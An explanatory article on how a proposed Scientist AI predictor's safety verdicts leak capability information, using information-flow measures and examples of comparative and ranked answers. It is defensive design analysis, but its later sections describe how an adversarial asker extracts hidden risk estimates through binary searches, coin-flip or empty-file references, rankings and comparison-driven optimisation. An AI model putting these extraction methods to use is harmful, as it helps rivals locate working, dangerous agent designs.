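# Answer formats that convey safety verdicts while withholding capability detail

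## Why the form of a safety answer matters

An answer format is the fixed set of replies a system can give to a question, and the rule for choosing among them. A smoke detector has two replies, alarm and silence. A weather service that gives the chance of rain in steps of ten percentage points has eleven. For most questions the choice of format is a matter of convenience, but it matters much more when the same reply contains both information the reader should have and information that should be withheld from them.

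AI safety researchers would like to know whether a proposed AI agent, a program that plans and acts on its own in pursuit of a goal, would be dangerous if built. Suppose a machine could answer this reliably. An incapable agent can rarely do harm, so a warning that a design is dangerous is also a strong hint that it works. A rival developer could take that warning as a reason to build it.

### The Scientist AI proposal

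The Scientist AI is so far a proposal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article in the Canadian press.

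A predictor here is an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and does not act on its own. The asker is whoever questions the predictor and reads its answers, whether or not that person is honest. The asker enters a statement, and the predictor returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. A statement can also come with a context, so that the same statement gets different probabilities under different assumptions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write this as Q(y | x), where Q is the predictor, y the statement and x the context.

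Today's language models learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards for answers that people like, and Bengio and colleagues worry that both steps can give a model aims that nobody intended. Their predictor would instead learn from data that distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that it has to explain why people write what they write rather than copy them. Its training would not reward it for what happens after people read its forecasts. For example, it would gain nothing if its forecast of a bank failure set off a run on the bank. It could still forecast the effects of an action, including those of publishing its own answer, but its training would give it no reason to favor one effect over another.

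Bengio and colleagues call the resulting answers honest, meaning calibrated and free of strategy. If a predictor is calibrated, 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen. Honest answers can still be wrong because data and computing power are limited. It is also not settled that anyone can build such a predictor. The 2026 paper lists requirements for sorting the training data but gives no finished algorithm, and its argument for accuracy depends on data and computation continuing to grow. But choosing an answer format is harder if the predictor works well, because a better predictor's answers can reveal more.

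Safety research is one of the predictor's main purposes. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues want it to speed up science in general, guard against unsafe agents, and help people build smarter AI systems more safely. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI breaks at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. The same check can start while developers are still training the agent. The predictor would then examine the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and flag the dangerous cases.

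Bengio and colleagues also want scientists to use the predictor to find out whether an assuredly safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to design one. They would trust a predictor with this work more than an AI agent with its own aims, which might offer its human colleagues a design with a back door that none of them can find.

"Is it possible?" and "how?" are very different things to ask. A reply to the latter is a set of instructions.

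### Safety verdict and capability detail

The safety verdict is the part of an answer about how dangerous a design is. Capability detail is information that helps someone build a working agent, including the bare fact that a design works. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give an example that involves both. An agent proposes to install a software patch, and a predictor separately estimates how likely the patch is to repair the vulnerability, to interrupt an essential service, and to open another security hole. The first estimate concerns capability, and the other two concern safety. Few people would object to releasing all three for a patch, but when the answer is about the design of a powerful agent, the chance that the design works may be the most valuable number in it.

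Telling an asker that a design works gives away a capability detail, even when the asker submitted the design. A thousand blueprints are of little use to someone who cannot tell which twenty are any good, and building them to find out is slow and expensive. The Manhattan Project, for example, guarded its methods closely, but the destruction of Hiroshima revealed its biggest secret, that an atomic bomb was possible.

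In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) named and classified the risks of spreading true information. He separates hazardous data, such as the plans for a thermonuclear weapon, from hazardous ideas, which create risk even without a detailed specification. The verdict "this design works" is closer to a hazardous idea, so a predictor can reveal capability detail without reproducing any part of a blueprint.

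A safety answer can help someone cause harm even if it is a single number. LawZero imagines a user who enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that this is true. The figure contains no chemistry, but someone with a long list of doubtful recipes could use it to pick this one as worth trying. In the example, the system withholds the number because it estimates a 30% chance that releasing it would cause harm.

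### What a dishonest asker can do

Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor whose own errors add up to a dangerous plan. They exclude adversarial queries and people who deliberately put an honest predictor to harmful use, so their argument does not settle how a predictor should deal with such people. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also excludes deliberate misuse. The 2025 paper had already raised a related danger, that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. Honesty does not prevent misuse, because a rival gets the same true estimate as a safety researcher unless something outside the predictor intervenes.

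An answer format must protect capability detail even from an asker who knows exactly how the format works, because an employee could reveal its rules. Cryptographers have reasoned this way since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. For a predictor, this means assuming that the asker knows every permitted reply and the rule for choosing between them, and that only the predictor's internal workings and unreleased estimates stay secret.

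The asker also has prior beliefs. Someone who has spent years building agents already has a fair idea of which designs are promising and needs only a small hint. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) calls this kind of opponent an inferential adversary. Such an adversary starts with some belief about the answer to a forbidden question, asks a model a series of permitted questions, and succeeds to the extent that the replies improve that belief. Safety tests often check whether a model ever produces forbidden text, and an inferential adversary can easily evade this check because permitted text is enough. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) found that even ordinary replies to harmless requests can let an observer work out what a language model has been told to keep secret.

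An asker can usually follow one answer with another question. The predictor in the 2025 plan keeps no memory between queries, as a precaution against hidden aims that persist from one query to the next. It therefore cannot connect a question with earlier ones, and any record-keeping falls to the software around it. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many releases, each acceptable on its own, could add up to a larger effect. They leave this as a condition that someone must check or assume for each deployment.

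Askers can also pool the answers they get, so limiting the number of questions per account is a weak defense. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude and train their own models on the replies. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The labs were trying to copy Claude's skills, but the same method would work for collecting safety verdicts.

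### A thousand designs

An example with invented numbers can show how much a verdict reveals. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate designs for an agent. Twenty of them work, meaning the finished agent can carry out the tasks people give it, and ten of those twenty are dangerous. Of the 980 that do not work, one is still dangerous, perhaps because it copies itself across a network without ever doing anything useful. The predictor sorts every design correctly and replies either "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The asker knows all these totals but cannot tell the designs apart.

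| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Does not work | 1 | 979 | 980 |
| Total | 11 | 989 | 1,000 |

The asker picks a design at random. Before any reply, the chance that it works is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. This is the prior, the probability a person assigns before getting new information.

If the predictor replies "dangerous", the asker can strike out the 989 designs that would have drawn the other reply. Ten of the remaining 11 work, so the chance that the design works rises from 2% to about 91%. This updated probability is called the posterior. If the predictor had replied "not dangerous", 989 designs would remain, ten of them working, and the chance would have dropped to about 1%.

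The asker's question was about danger, but the answer also revealed information about capability with almost no extra effort on the asker's part. Leakage is how much an answer improves the asker's knowledge of what the format was supposed to withhold.

Bayes' rule does the same count with probabilities, which helps when there is no list to strike names from. The posterior equals the prior, times the chance of getting this reply if the design works, divided by the overall chance of getting this reply:

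P(works | dangerous) = P(dangerous | works) × P(works) / P(dangerous) = 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.011 ≈ 0.91

The vertical bar means "given that". The 0.5 is the share of working designs that are dangerous, and the 0.011 (11 in 1,000) is the share of all designs that are dangerous.

Odds make it easier to see where the jump comes from. The prior odds that a design works are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A working design draws the reply "dangerous" half the time, and a design that does not work draws it one time in 980, so the reply is 490 times as likely for a working design. Multiplying the prior odds by 490 gives 490 to 49, or 10 to 1, which matches the earlier count of ten working designs and one that does not work.

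The factor of 490 depends only on how often working and non-working designs each get the reply "dangerous". The asker's final estimate of whether a design works also depends on their prior. With the same rates as before, the reply moves an expert whose designs work half the time from 50% to 99.8%, and an amateur whose designs work one time in 10,000 from 0.01% to just under 5%. It isn't obvious which of them has learned more, and a sensible measure of leakage has to provide a way to decide.

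The two replies also differ greatly in frequency and effect. The asker gets "not dangerous" 989 times in 1,000, and it only lowers the estimated chance of danger from 2% to 1%. "Dangerous" is rare, but it raises the estimate to 91%. Weighted by how often each reply comes up, the two posteriors average exactly the 2% that the asker started with. This is true of every format, provided the asker's prior is right, so no set of replies can raise the asker's estimate on average. A format can, however, limit how far apart its replies push the estimates.

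The two-reply format helps reckless people find working designs far more than it helps careful people. A careful researcher learns which eleven designs to avoid, which is valuable. But if she wants designs that both work and are safe, the verdict leaves ten of them mixed in with 979 duds. Someone who doesn't mind danger only has to search the eleven designs to avoid, ten of which work.

A safety verdict leaks information about capability only when danger is correlated with working. Suppose danger were just as common among the designs that fail, with 490 of those 980 dangerous. Then 500 designs would draw the reply "dangerous", ten of them would work, and the asker's chance of having a working design would still be 2%. Real designs probably don't fit this pattern, because most of the ways an agent could do serious harm require it to be good at something. The true proportions are unknown, but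 as long as danger is more common among designs that work than among designs that don't, the reply "dangerous" is evidence that a design works.

Staying silent about every design would stop the leak and also throw away the warning. Between silence and the plain two-word verdict, a predictor could answer with:

- comparisons, such as "design A is more dangerous than design B";
- conditional statements, such as "if this design works, the chance that it is dangerous is 50%";
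- coarse risk categories, such as low, medium and high;
- probabilities that it rounds to a few steps;
- refusals on some questions and answers on the rest;
- noisy answers, in which chance sometimes flips the verdict;
- proofs that a design meets a safety standard, which do not show the design itself.

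## Measuring how much an answer gives away

Comparing these formats requires a numerical measure of leakage, and several exist. Most come from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer science that studies how much an attacker can learn from a program's visible output about a secret inside it. Researchers in the field describe the program as a channel, which is a table giving the probability of each output for each possible secret. An answer format is a channel too. For the thousand designs, if the secret is whether a design works, the table has two rows. A working design gets the reply "dangerous" with probability 1/2, and a dud gets it with probability 1/980.

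### Entropy and mutual information

The usual unit of information is the bit, the amount a person gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Rarer outcomes carry more. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-eight event gives 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s, is the average of this quantity over all possible outcomes:

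H(X) = Σ p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely, as Malacaria (2011) explains in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability Measures of Information Flow*.

The predictor in the example replies "dangerous" 1.1% of the time, so the entropy of its verdict is

0.011 × log₂(1/0.011) + 0.989 × log₂(1/0.989) ≈ 0.0716 + 0.0158 ≈ 0.087 bits

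The predictor never makes a mistake, so the verdict removes all the asker's uncertainty about danger, which is 0.087 bits. That is much less than one bit because the asker could nearly always have guessed the verdict.

Whether the design works is a different question, and the verdict settles it only partly. Mutual information is the entropy that an answer removes on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

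Here X is the secret, Y is the reply, and H(X | Y) is the average entropy of the secret once the asker has seen the reply. Before the reply, the design has a 2% chance of working, which gives an entropy of 0.141 bits. The entropy is 0.439 bits after "dangerous" and 0.082 bits after "not dangerous". Weighting those two values by how often each reply occurs gives H(X | Y) = 0.085 bits, so the verdict leaks 0.141 − 0.085 = 0.056 bits about whether the design works.

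That small figure, about an eighteenth of the information in a coin flip, is an average over two very different replies. "Not dangerous" hardly changes what the asker believes, while the rare reply "dangerous" raises the chance that the design works from 2% to 91%, a 45-fold increase. Yet "dangerous" also leaves the asker less certain as measured by entropy, which rises from 0.141 to 0.439 bits because 91% is closer to even odds than 2% is.

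The average also depends heavily on the prior. The expert whose designs work half the time gets 0.31 bits per verdict from the same format, and the amateur whose designs work one time in 10,000 gets about 0.0004. The expert learns far more as measured by mutual information, but the reply "dangerous" only doubles the expert's belief that a design works and multiplies the amateur's by about 470.

### Smith's two programs

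In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith argued that mutual information is a poor guide to security. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce his argument, which uses two small programs. Each program holds a secret number of 8k bits, with every value equally likely. When k is 16, the number has 128 bits, a common length for an encryption key.

An all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if the secret is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. A trickle program always prints only the last 17 bits of the secret.

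The all-or-nothing program leaks about 16.2 bits on average and the trickle program leaks 17, so the trickle program is slightly worse by mutual information. But the all-or-nothing program is more useful to an attacker, because it reveals the entire key one time in eight. The trickle program leaves 111 bits unknown, so the attacker's best guess succeeds one time in 2¹¹¹.

Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, explains the source of the mismatch. Shannon wanted to know how much information a noisy channel can carry over many uses, so an average is the right measure for his purpose. But an attacker may see only one output and, with luck, can learn enough from it.

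Malacaria replies that Smith's contrast depends on every secret being equally likely, which is a fact about the secret, not the program. He compares deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same secret, under all possible priors. One program leaks at least as much as another under every prior exactly when its outputs distinguish every pair of secrets that the other's outputs distinguish. This holds whether leakage is measured by entropy or by the attacker's chance of guessing right. Smith's two programs each distinguish some secrets that the other does not, so neither is worse under every prior.

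For answer formats, this is reassuring when one format is a finer version of another, such as five risk categories made by splitting up three. But a single figure like 0.056 bits still depends on the particular prior used to calculate it.

### The chance of guessing right in one try

Smith's alternative starts from the attack. The vulnerability of a secret is the chance that an attacker's best single guess is right. Before any answer, this is the probability of the likeliest value. After an answer, it is the probability of whatever value is then likeliest, averaged over the replies. Min-entropy leakage is the gain in this chance, expressed in bits:

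leakage = log₂(chance of a right guess after the answer / chance before)

The all-or-nothing program raises an attacker's chance of guessing the secret from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to about 1 in 8, a leak of 125 bits. The trickle program still leaks 17 bits, so the measure now ranks the two programs as an attacker would.

This measure does badly on the safety verdict, though. Before any reply, the asker's best guess about a random design is that it doesn't work, which is right 98% of the time. After the verdict, the asker guesses "works" if the answer was "dangerous" and "doesn't work" if it was "not dangerous", and is right 98.9% of the time. The leakage is log₂(0.989/0.98), or 0.013 bits, which is even less than the mutual information.

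*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes a cancer test with the same problem. The disease affects one person in 125. The test catches 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. A positive result raises the chance of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, which a doctor would find useful. But "no cancer" is still the best guess, so the min-entropy leakage is exactly zero.

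### What the asker wants to do with the secret

The trouble in both cases is that the asker gets as much credit for recognizing a dud, or a healthy patient, as for finding the rare case that matters. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, fixed this by making the asker's aims part of the calculation. A gain function g(w, x) gives the benefit of choosing w when the secret is x. The choice can be a guess at the secret, but it can also be a decision, such as which design to build. The asker picks the choice with the highest expected gain:

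V_g = max over w of Σ p(x) × g(w, x)

The g-leakage is log₂ of the ratio of this value after the answer, averaged over the replies, to its value before. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which an exact guess gains 1 and any other guess gains 0. Other gain functions assign some gain to near misses or partial guesses. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) also defines a gain function for an attacker who gets several tries, in which the gain is 1 if the secret is on a short list of guesses.

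Suppose a reckless rival can afford to build only one design. He gains 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and he does not care about danger. Without help, he succeeds 2% of the time. Now let him ask about one randomly chosen design. If the reply is "dangerous" he builds it, and otherwise he builds one of the other 999:

0.011 × 0.909 + 0.989 × 0.020 ≈ 0.030

His chance of success rises from 2% to about 3%, a factor of 1.49. In bits that is 0.57, ten times the mutual information.

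A careful researcher wants a design that both works and is safe, and she starts with a 1% chance of getting one. If the reply is "not dangerous", she builds the design she asked about. Otherwise, she picks another. Her chance rises to 1.01%, a relative gain of about 1%, while the same answer improves the reckless rival's chance by about half.

### Capacity and the number of replies

The designer of a format does not know the asker's prior or aims, and so needs a limit that holds for any prior and any aims. A format's capacity is the most it can leak in one answer, whatever the asker believed before.

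Capacity can be far above the leakage to a typical asker. Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a password check that accepts or rejects a guess. If the password is a random 64-bit string, a single check leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. If the attacker already knows enough that the guess has an even chance of being right, the same check leaks one bit. The safety verdict likewise carries 0.087 bits about danger for an asker who expects danger 1.1% of the time, and one bit for an asker who thinks danger and safety equally likely.

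The simplest limit depends only on the number of possible replies. *With k possible replies, one answer multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most k.*

An answer chosen from k possible replies can improve the asker's chance of guessing correctly by a factor of at most k, or log₂ k bits. To see why, suppose an asker without an answer picks one of the k replies at random and makes the guess he would have made on receiving it. One time in k, he picks the reply the predictor would have given, and his guess is as good as it would have been with a real answer. His chance of being right without an answer is therefore at least 1/k of his chance with one.

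A format with two possible replies can at most double an attacker's chance of guessing a secret, and one that rounds probabilities to eleven values can multiply it by up to 11. An attacker with a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing an encryption key therefore still has almost no chance after a yes-or-no answer.

This limit is the same for every format with k replies. A tighter one depends on how the replies vary with the secret. For each reply y, let m(y) be the highest probability of y under any secret. The min-entropy capacity, the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors, is log₂ of the sum of m(y) over all replies. When the reply is the verdict and the secret is whether a design works, the sum is 1/2 + 979/980 ≈ 1.499, which gives 0.58 bits.

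Alvim and colleagues proved in 2012 that this figure also limits g-leakage for every prior and every gain function, provided that no gain is negative. Their result goes by the name of the miracle theorem, and the proof takes one line of algebra. For any reply y and any choice w,

Σ p(x) × P(y | x) × g(w, x) ≤ m(y) × Σ p(x) × g(w, x) ≤ m(y) × V_g

The left side is the part of the asker's expected gain that comes from receiving y and choosing w. Adding these parts over all replies, with the best w for each, shows that the expected gain after an answer is at most V_g times the sum of the m(y). The reckless rival's factor of 1.49 was very close to this maximum, so he could not have got much more out of the verdict with any other aim.

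The condition about negative gains matters in practice. The first inequality replaces each P(y | x) with the larger number m(y), which could make the sum smaller if a gain were negative. The asker who pretends to have an answer acts foolishly whenever he picks the wrong reply, and the proof works only if he loses nothing by doing so.

Suppose building an agent costs $1 million and a working agent is worth $10 million. With a 2% chance of success, the rival would lose $800,000 on average, so he doesn't build, and his expected profit is zero. With one verdict, he builds only if it is "dangerous", and he then expects to make about $8.1 million. This happens 1.1% of the time, so the verdict raises his expected profit from zero to about $89,000, an increase that can't be expressed as a factor of two or any other multiple.

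In their 2014 paper, Alvim and colleagues recommend subtracting gains instead of dividing them when they represent money. Adding a constant to every gain can then remove the negative numbers without changing the difference, though it does change the ratio. If the rival counts the $1 million he keeps by not building, his expected wealth rises from $1,000,000 to $1,089,000, a factor of only 1.09. The factor-of-k bound therefore applies to the rival's chance of success but not to his profit.

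It does not cap reductions in risk either. If the careful researcher built a design at random, it would be dangerous 1.1% of the time. If she first gets a verdict with two possible replies, she builds a dangerous design only when the reply is "dangerous" and the untested replacement is dangerous too. This happens about 0.011% of the time, a hundredfold reduction in her risk.

The bound also covers secrets that the designer never thought of. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who works on privacy, imagined an attacker who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. The average height of Lithuanian women, a harmless statistic in itself, would reveal Turing's height to this attacker. Alvim and colleagues proved in 2014 that leakage about a correlated secret can't exceed the capacity of the channel, whatever the correlation, and Mestel turned their upper limit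 into an exact formula. An asker might take "dangerous" as a sign that a design works, or that it came from a strong laboratory, but one verdict with two possible replies at most doubles the chance of guessing either correctly.

Counting replies is also practical. Heusser and Malacaria used a program checker to find out whether functions in the Linux operating system could produce more than a set number of distinguishable outputs. They tested four officially reported leaks and proved that the official patches had closed three of them. For a predictor, the count has to include everything the asker can observe. If the delay before a verdict varies with the design, a predictor with two possible verdicts may give twenty distinguishable replies. The bound also applies to only one answer, and the factors can multiply over repeated questions.

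### Average and worst case

The limit of two applies to an average over the replies, so a single reply can raise belief 45-fold without breaking it. "Dangerous" comes up 1.1% of the time and multiplies the chance that the design works by 45, which contributes 0.011 × 45 ≈ 0.5 to the average. "Not dangerous" contributes about 1.0, because it hardly changes the asker's confidence that the design doesn't work. The total is the 1.5 that the capacity formula gave.

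In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022), Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues proposed measuring each reply separately. They find the value of the secret whose probability the reply raises by the largest factor, and take the logarithm of that factor. *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) uses an equivalent definition, in which that factor is the largest by which the reply can raise an asker's expected gain under any gain function without negative gains. The measure therefore covers every aim the asker might have, as capacity does, but doesn't average over replies.

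For the thousand designs, the different measures of what a verdict leaks about whether a design works are far apart:

| Measure | Factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | – | 0.056 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1.01 | 0.013 |
| g-leakage, rival who builds one design | 1.49 | 0.57 |
| Min-entropy capacity | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| Pointwise leakage of "not dangerous" | 1.01 | 0.014 |
| Pointwise leakage of "dangerous" | 45 | 5.5 |

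Saeidian and colleagues give a small example of two formats that both have a capacity of exactly one bit but differ in how much a single reply can reveal. There are three equally likely secrets and three possible replies. In the first format, every reply raises the probability of one secret from 1/3 to 2/3. In the second, one reply appears only for a single secret and so identifies it with certainty.

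Which figure to use depends on how much harm one lucky asker can do. If 1,000 rivals each ask about a different design, most of them learn almost nothing, and the average describes their experience well. But eleven are told "dangerous", and ten of those now hold a working design that is also dangerous. These ten are the cases that matter for a safety verdict, so an average is the wrong figure to rely on. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) likewise criticizes average measures in general because they can severely understate the risk from rare but revealing outputs.

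Bayes' rule also implies that a single reply with probability q can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1/q. A reply that the predictor gives half the time can at most double that probability, while one that it gives 1.1% of the time can multiply it by up to 91. A designer who worries about the worst case should therefore avoid rare replies, but if dangerous designs are rare, an accurate warning has to be rare too.

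### Processing an answer cannot add information

The data-processing inequality is a standard result of information theory. If Z is computed from Y alone, without another look at the secret X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Anyone who has Y could do the same processing and get Z, so having Z can't be better than having Y. This is true whatever the asker wants, and the same argument applies to min-entropy leakage and g-leakage.

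This means that the asker cannot extract more information from a reply than it contained, however they analyze it. It also means that the predictor's operator can use software to reduce a detailed estimate to a coarse category and release only the category, which will never leak more than the estimate would have. The guarantee no longer holds if the software consults the blueprint again, for instance to add an explanation.

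The converse also holds. Alvim and colleagues reported in 2014 that one format leaks no more than another for every prior and every gain function only if it is equivalent to the other format followed by some processing. Any other change of format could leak more, depending on who the askers are and what they want.

Saeidian and colleagues found that leakage guarantees that allow rare exceptions can fail after the replies are processed, and they defined a stricter version that still holds. For example, suppose an operator promises that at most 2% of replies will cause a more than 20-fold increase in the belief that a design works. The plain verdict meets this limit because only 1.1% of replies are "dangerous". If the software then randomly relabels one in every hundred "not dangerous" replies as "dangerous", the average leakage falls. But 2.1% of replies are now "dangerous", and each still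 raises the belief 24-fold, so the limit is exceeded.

The inequality also doesn't account for effort. A blueprint determines whether a design works, much as the product of two large primes determines the primes. The verdict would therefore leak zero bits to an asker who has the blueprint and unlimited computing power. The example avoids this by using the asker's own belief, a 2% chance, and treating whatever she can't work out as unknown. Real askers have limited time and computing power, so processing can help them even when it adds no information. For example, a one-line summary of 400 pages of raw estimates contains nothing new, but it may be the only part a rival can use.

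### When one bit is decisive

The number of bits in an answer measures how surprising it is, not how much harm it could do. A list of random lottery numbers contains hundreds of bits and endangers nobody. In 1775 Paul Revere arranged a signal of at most one bit to show which way the British troops were leaving Boston, with one lantern in a church tower for the land route and two for the water. If the secret is whether a certain design for a powerful agent works, a one-bit answer reveals all of it.

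Gain functions answer part of this objection, because they can give the decisive fact a high value and the lottery numbers none. But dividing one gain by another can hide the difference again. The 2014 paper has an example with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals one user's password. An attacker who wants all the passwords goes from 1 chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. An attacker who wants any one password goes from 1 chance in 1,024 to certainty. The leakage is 10 bits in both cases. The paper suggests, roughly, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

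Someone must still specify the gains, but an operator may not know what an asker wants, and information that is harmless now may become valuable later. Capacity avoids this problem by covering all non-negative gain functions at once, but it only limits the factor by which an answer can multiply the asker's expected gain. The harm from a given factor depends on the asker's starting chance of success. A two-reply format can at most double that chance. Doubling a one-in-a-billion chance of building a dangerous agent hardly matters, but an expert whose designs already work half the time could reach certainty, so the limit gives no protection in that case.

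## Comparative and conditional answers

A predictor can help a careful researcher without giving the plain verdict "dangerous". It can identify which of two designs is more dangerous, or estimate how dangerous a design would be if it worked.

### What a comparison hides

The answer "Design A is safer than design B" does not reveal either design's risk, since it would be the same whether the risks were 0.1% and 0.2% or 40% and 80%. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, make the same point about any source that only reports which of two values is larger. Its replies stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the values, such as multiplying them all by the same positive number.

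If an asker picks two of the thousand designs at random, the predictor names the more dangerous one, or chooses at random if both or neither are dangerous. The chance that the named design works rises from 2% to about 3%, whereas the plain verdict "dangerous" raises it to 91%. The comparison reveals less because each of its two possible replies comes up half the time, so neither can more than double the probability that a design works.

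### Known reference points

Much of this protection disappears if the asker already knows the risk of some designs. Suppose he has 100 reference designs with risks of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. He first compares the new design with the one at 50%. If the new design is more dangerous, he tries the one at 75%, and if it is safer, the one at 25%. Each reply halves the remaining range, so seven questions are enough to find the new design's risk to within a percentage point.

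The reference in a comparison can be a chance event instead of an agent. In the query language that Bengio and colleagues define, the predictor can assess any statement that is either true or false. If an operator allowed comparisons between any two statements, the asker could use coins or dice as a reference for any level of risk, for example by comparing "design A will cause serious harm" with "ten fair coins will all land heads", which has a probability of about 0.1%.

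Restricting comparisons to agent designs blocks this method but leaves a similar one. The asker can submit a version of design B that starts only if a coin lands heads, which has about half of B's risk. If A is safer than this version, A has less than about half of B's risk. Using more coins lets the asker estimate the ratio more precisely. Ratios alone don't reveal the absolute risks, but an asker who knows one design's risk can use them to work out all the others.

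Anyone can make an empty file to use as a reference. If the format can report a tie, "design A is more dangerous than this empty file" means the same as "dangerous" in the example, and the chance that A works rises to 91%. Breaking ties with a coin flip helps only if the predictor keeps the result, because otherwise the asker can repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. A known reference can also be useful, as when arms inspectors compare a warhead with a trusted template.

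### What a ranking reveals

A ranking is a set of comparisons that the asker gets all at once. Twenty designs can be in 20! different orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so a ranking of them can convey up to

log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits

Twenty separate verdicts of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" convey at most 20 bits. A full ranking of the twenty designs conveys up to 61 bits, and reaches that maximum only if every order seemed equally likely to the asker beforehand. At most 20 of those bits can be about which designs work, because whether each one works is a yes-or-no fact. The rest would concern how the designs differ in degree, which may still interest a rival.

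An asker who can only compare two designs at a time needs at least 62 of the 190 possible comparisons to be sure of ranking twenty designs. Fewer can be enough if the designs vary in only a few ways. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) covers items that correspond to points in a d-dimensional space and are ranked by distance. For n such items, the number of comparisons needed grows only as d × log n if the asker chooses each pair based on earlier replies. If the pairs are random, the asker needs almost all of them. An operator can therefore greatly increase the number of comparisons needed by choosing the pairs instead of letting the asker choose them.

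A design's place in a long ranking can also reveal its absolute risk. If the predictor ranks all thousand designs by danger, the eleven dangerous ones come first, and ten of those work. A rival who knows these totals can build the top-ranked design with a 91% chance of success, although the predictor never labeled it dangerous. He could also find a dangerous design by running a knockout tournament of 999 pairwise comparisons, in which the more dangerous design always advances.

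Cryptographers have met the same problem with order-revealing encryption, which lets a database sort values without decrypting them. According to *Multi-Client Order-Revealing Encryption* (2018), attackers usually combine the order of the hidden values with their frequencies and outside knowledge of their distribution, and have recovered values more accurately than the theoretical analysis had suggested. Ties are a weakness here too. *Order-Preserving Encryption Using Approximate Integer Common Divisors* (2017) points out that if a scheme answers only "less" or "not less", two comparisons reveal whether two values are equal.

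### Searching with comparisons alone

So far the asker has had a fixed list of designs. He can also change a design slightly, ask whether the new version is more or less dangerous, keep whichever version he prefers, and repeat. Opticians find the right lens in a similar way, asking "better or worse?" until the patient sees no improvement.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved that a method can find the settings that minimize some quantity, such as the risk of a design, without a single numerical score. Their method picks one setting at random, finds nearly the best value for it while holding the others fixed, and then picks another setting.

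Comparisons are enough to tune one setting. Suppose the best value lies between 0 and 100. The asker first compares 50 with 25. If 25 gives a lower risk, the best value is below 50. Otherwise, he compares 50 with 75. If 75 gives a lower risk, the best value is above 50, and if not, it is between 25 and 75. Halving the range takes at most two comparisons, so twenty comparisons narrow it about a thousandfold. When the replies are sometimes wrong, Jamieson and colleagues repeat each comparison until they are confident of the answer.

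With typical noise, the comparison method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T questions, so four times as many questions halve it. No method that sees a noisy numerical score for each design can improve on this dependence on T, though the comparison method's error may still be larger by a factor of up to about n, the number of settings.

The proof has several conditions:

- The quantity must be strongly convex, meaning roughly that it forms a single bowl with no flat stretches, and its slope must not change too abruptly.
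- Each setting must be free to take any value, without upper or lower limits.
- Each comparison must be right more often than chance, although it may become less reliable as the two values get closer.

A probability can't satisfy both of the first two conditions, because it would have to rise above 100%. But rescaling the risk doesn't change exact comparisons, so it is enough for some rescaled version to have the right shape. If the risk has a single peak, a rival who wants the most dangerous design, because he expects it to be the most capable, can run the same search in reverse.

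Newer work by Richtárik and Mahran drops the requirement of strong convexity and assumes only a smooth convex function, which may have flat stretches at the bottom. They proved that one-bit comparisons are as efficient as exact scores, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for a function with 1,000 settings and an error of one part in 10,000 on their scale, their method needs on the order of 100,000 comparisons, while the best earlier comparison methods need on the order of a million.

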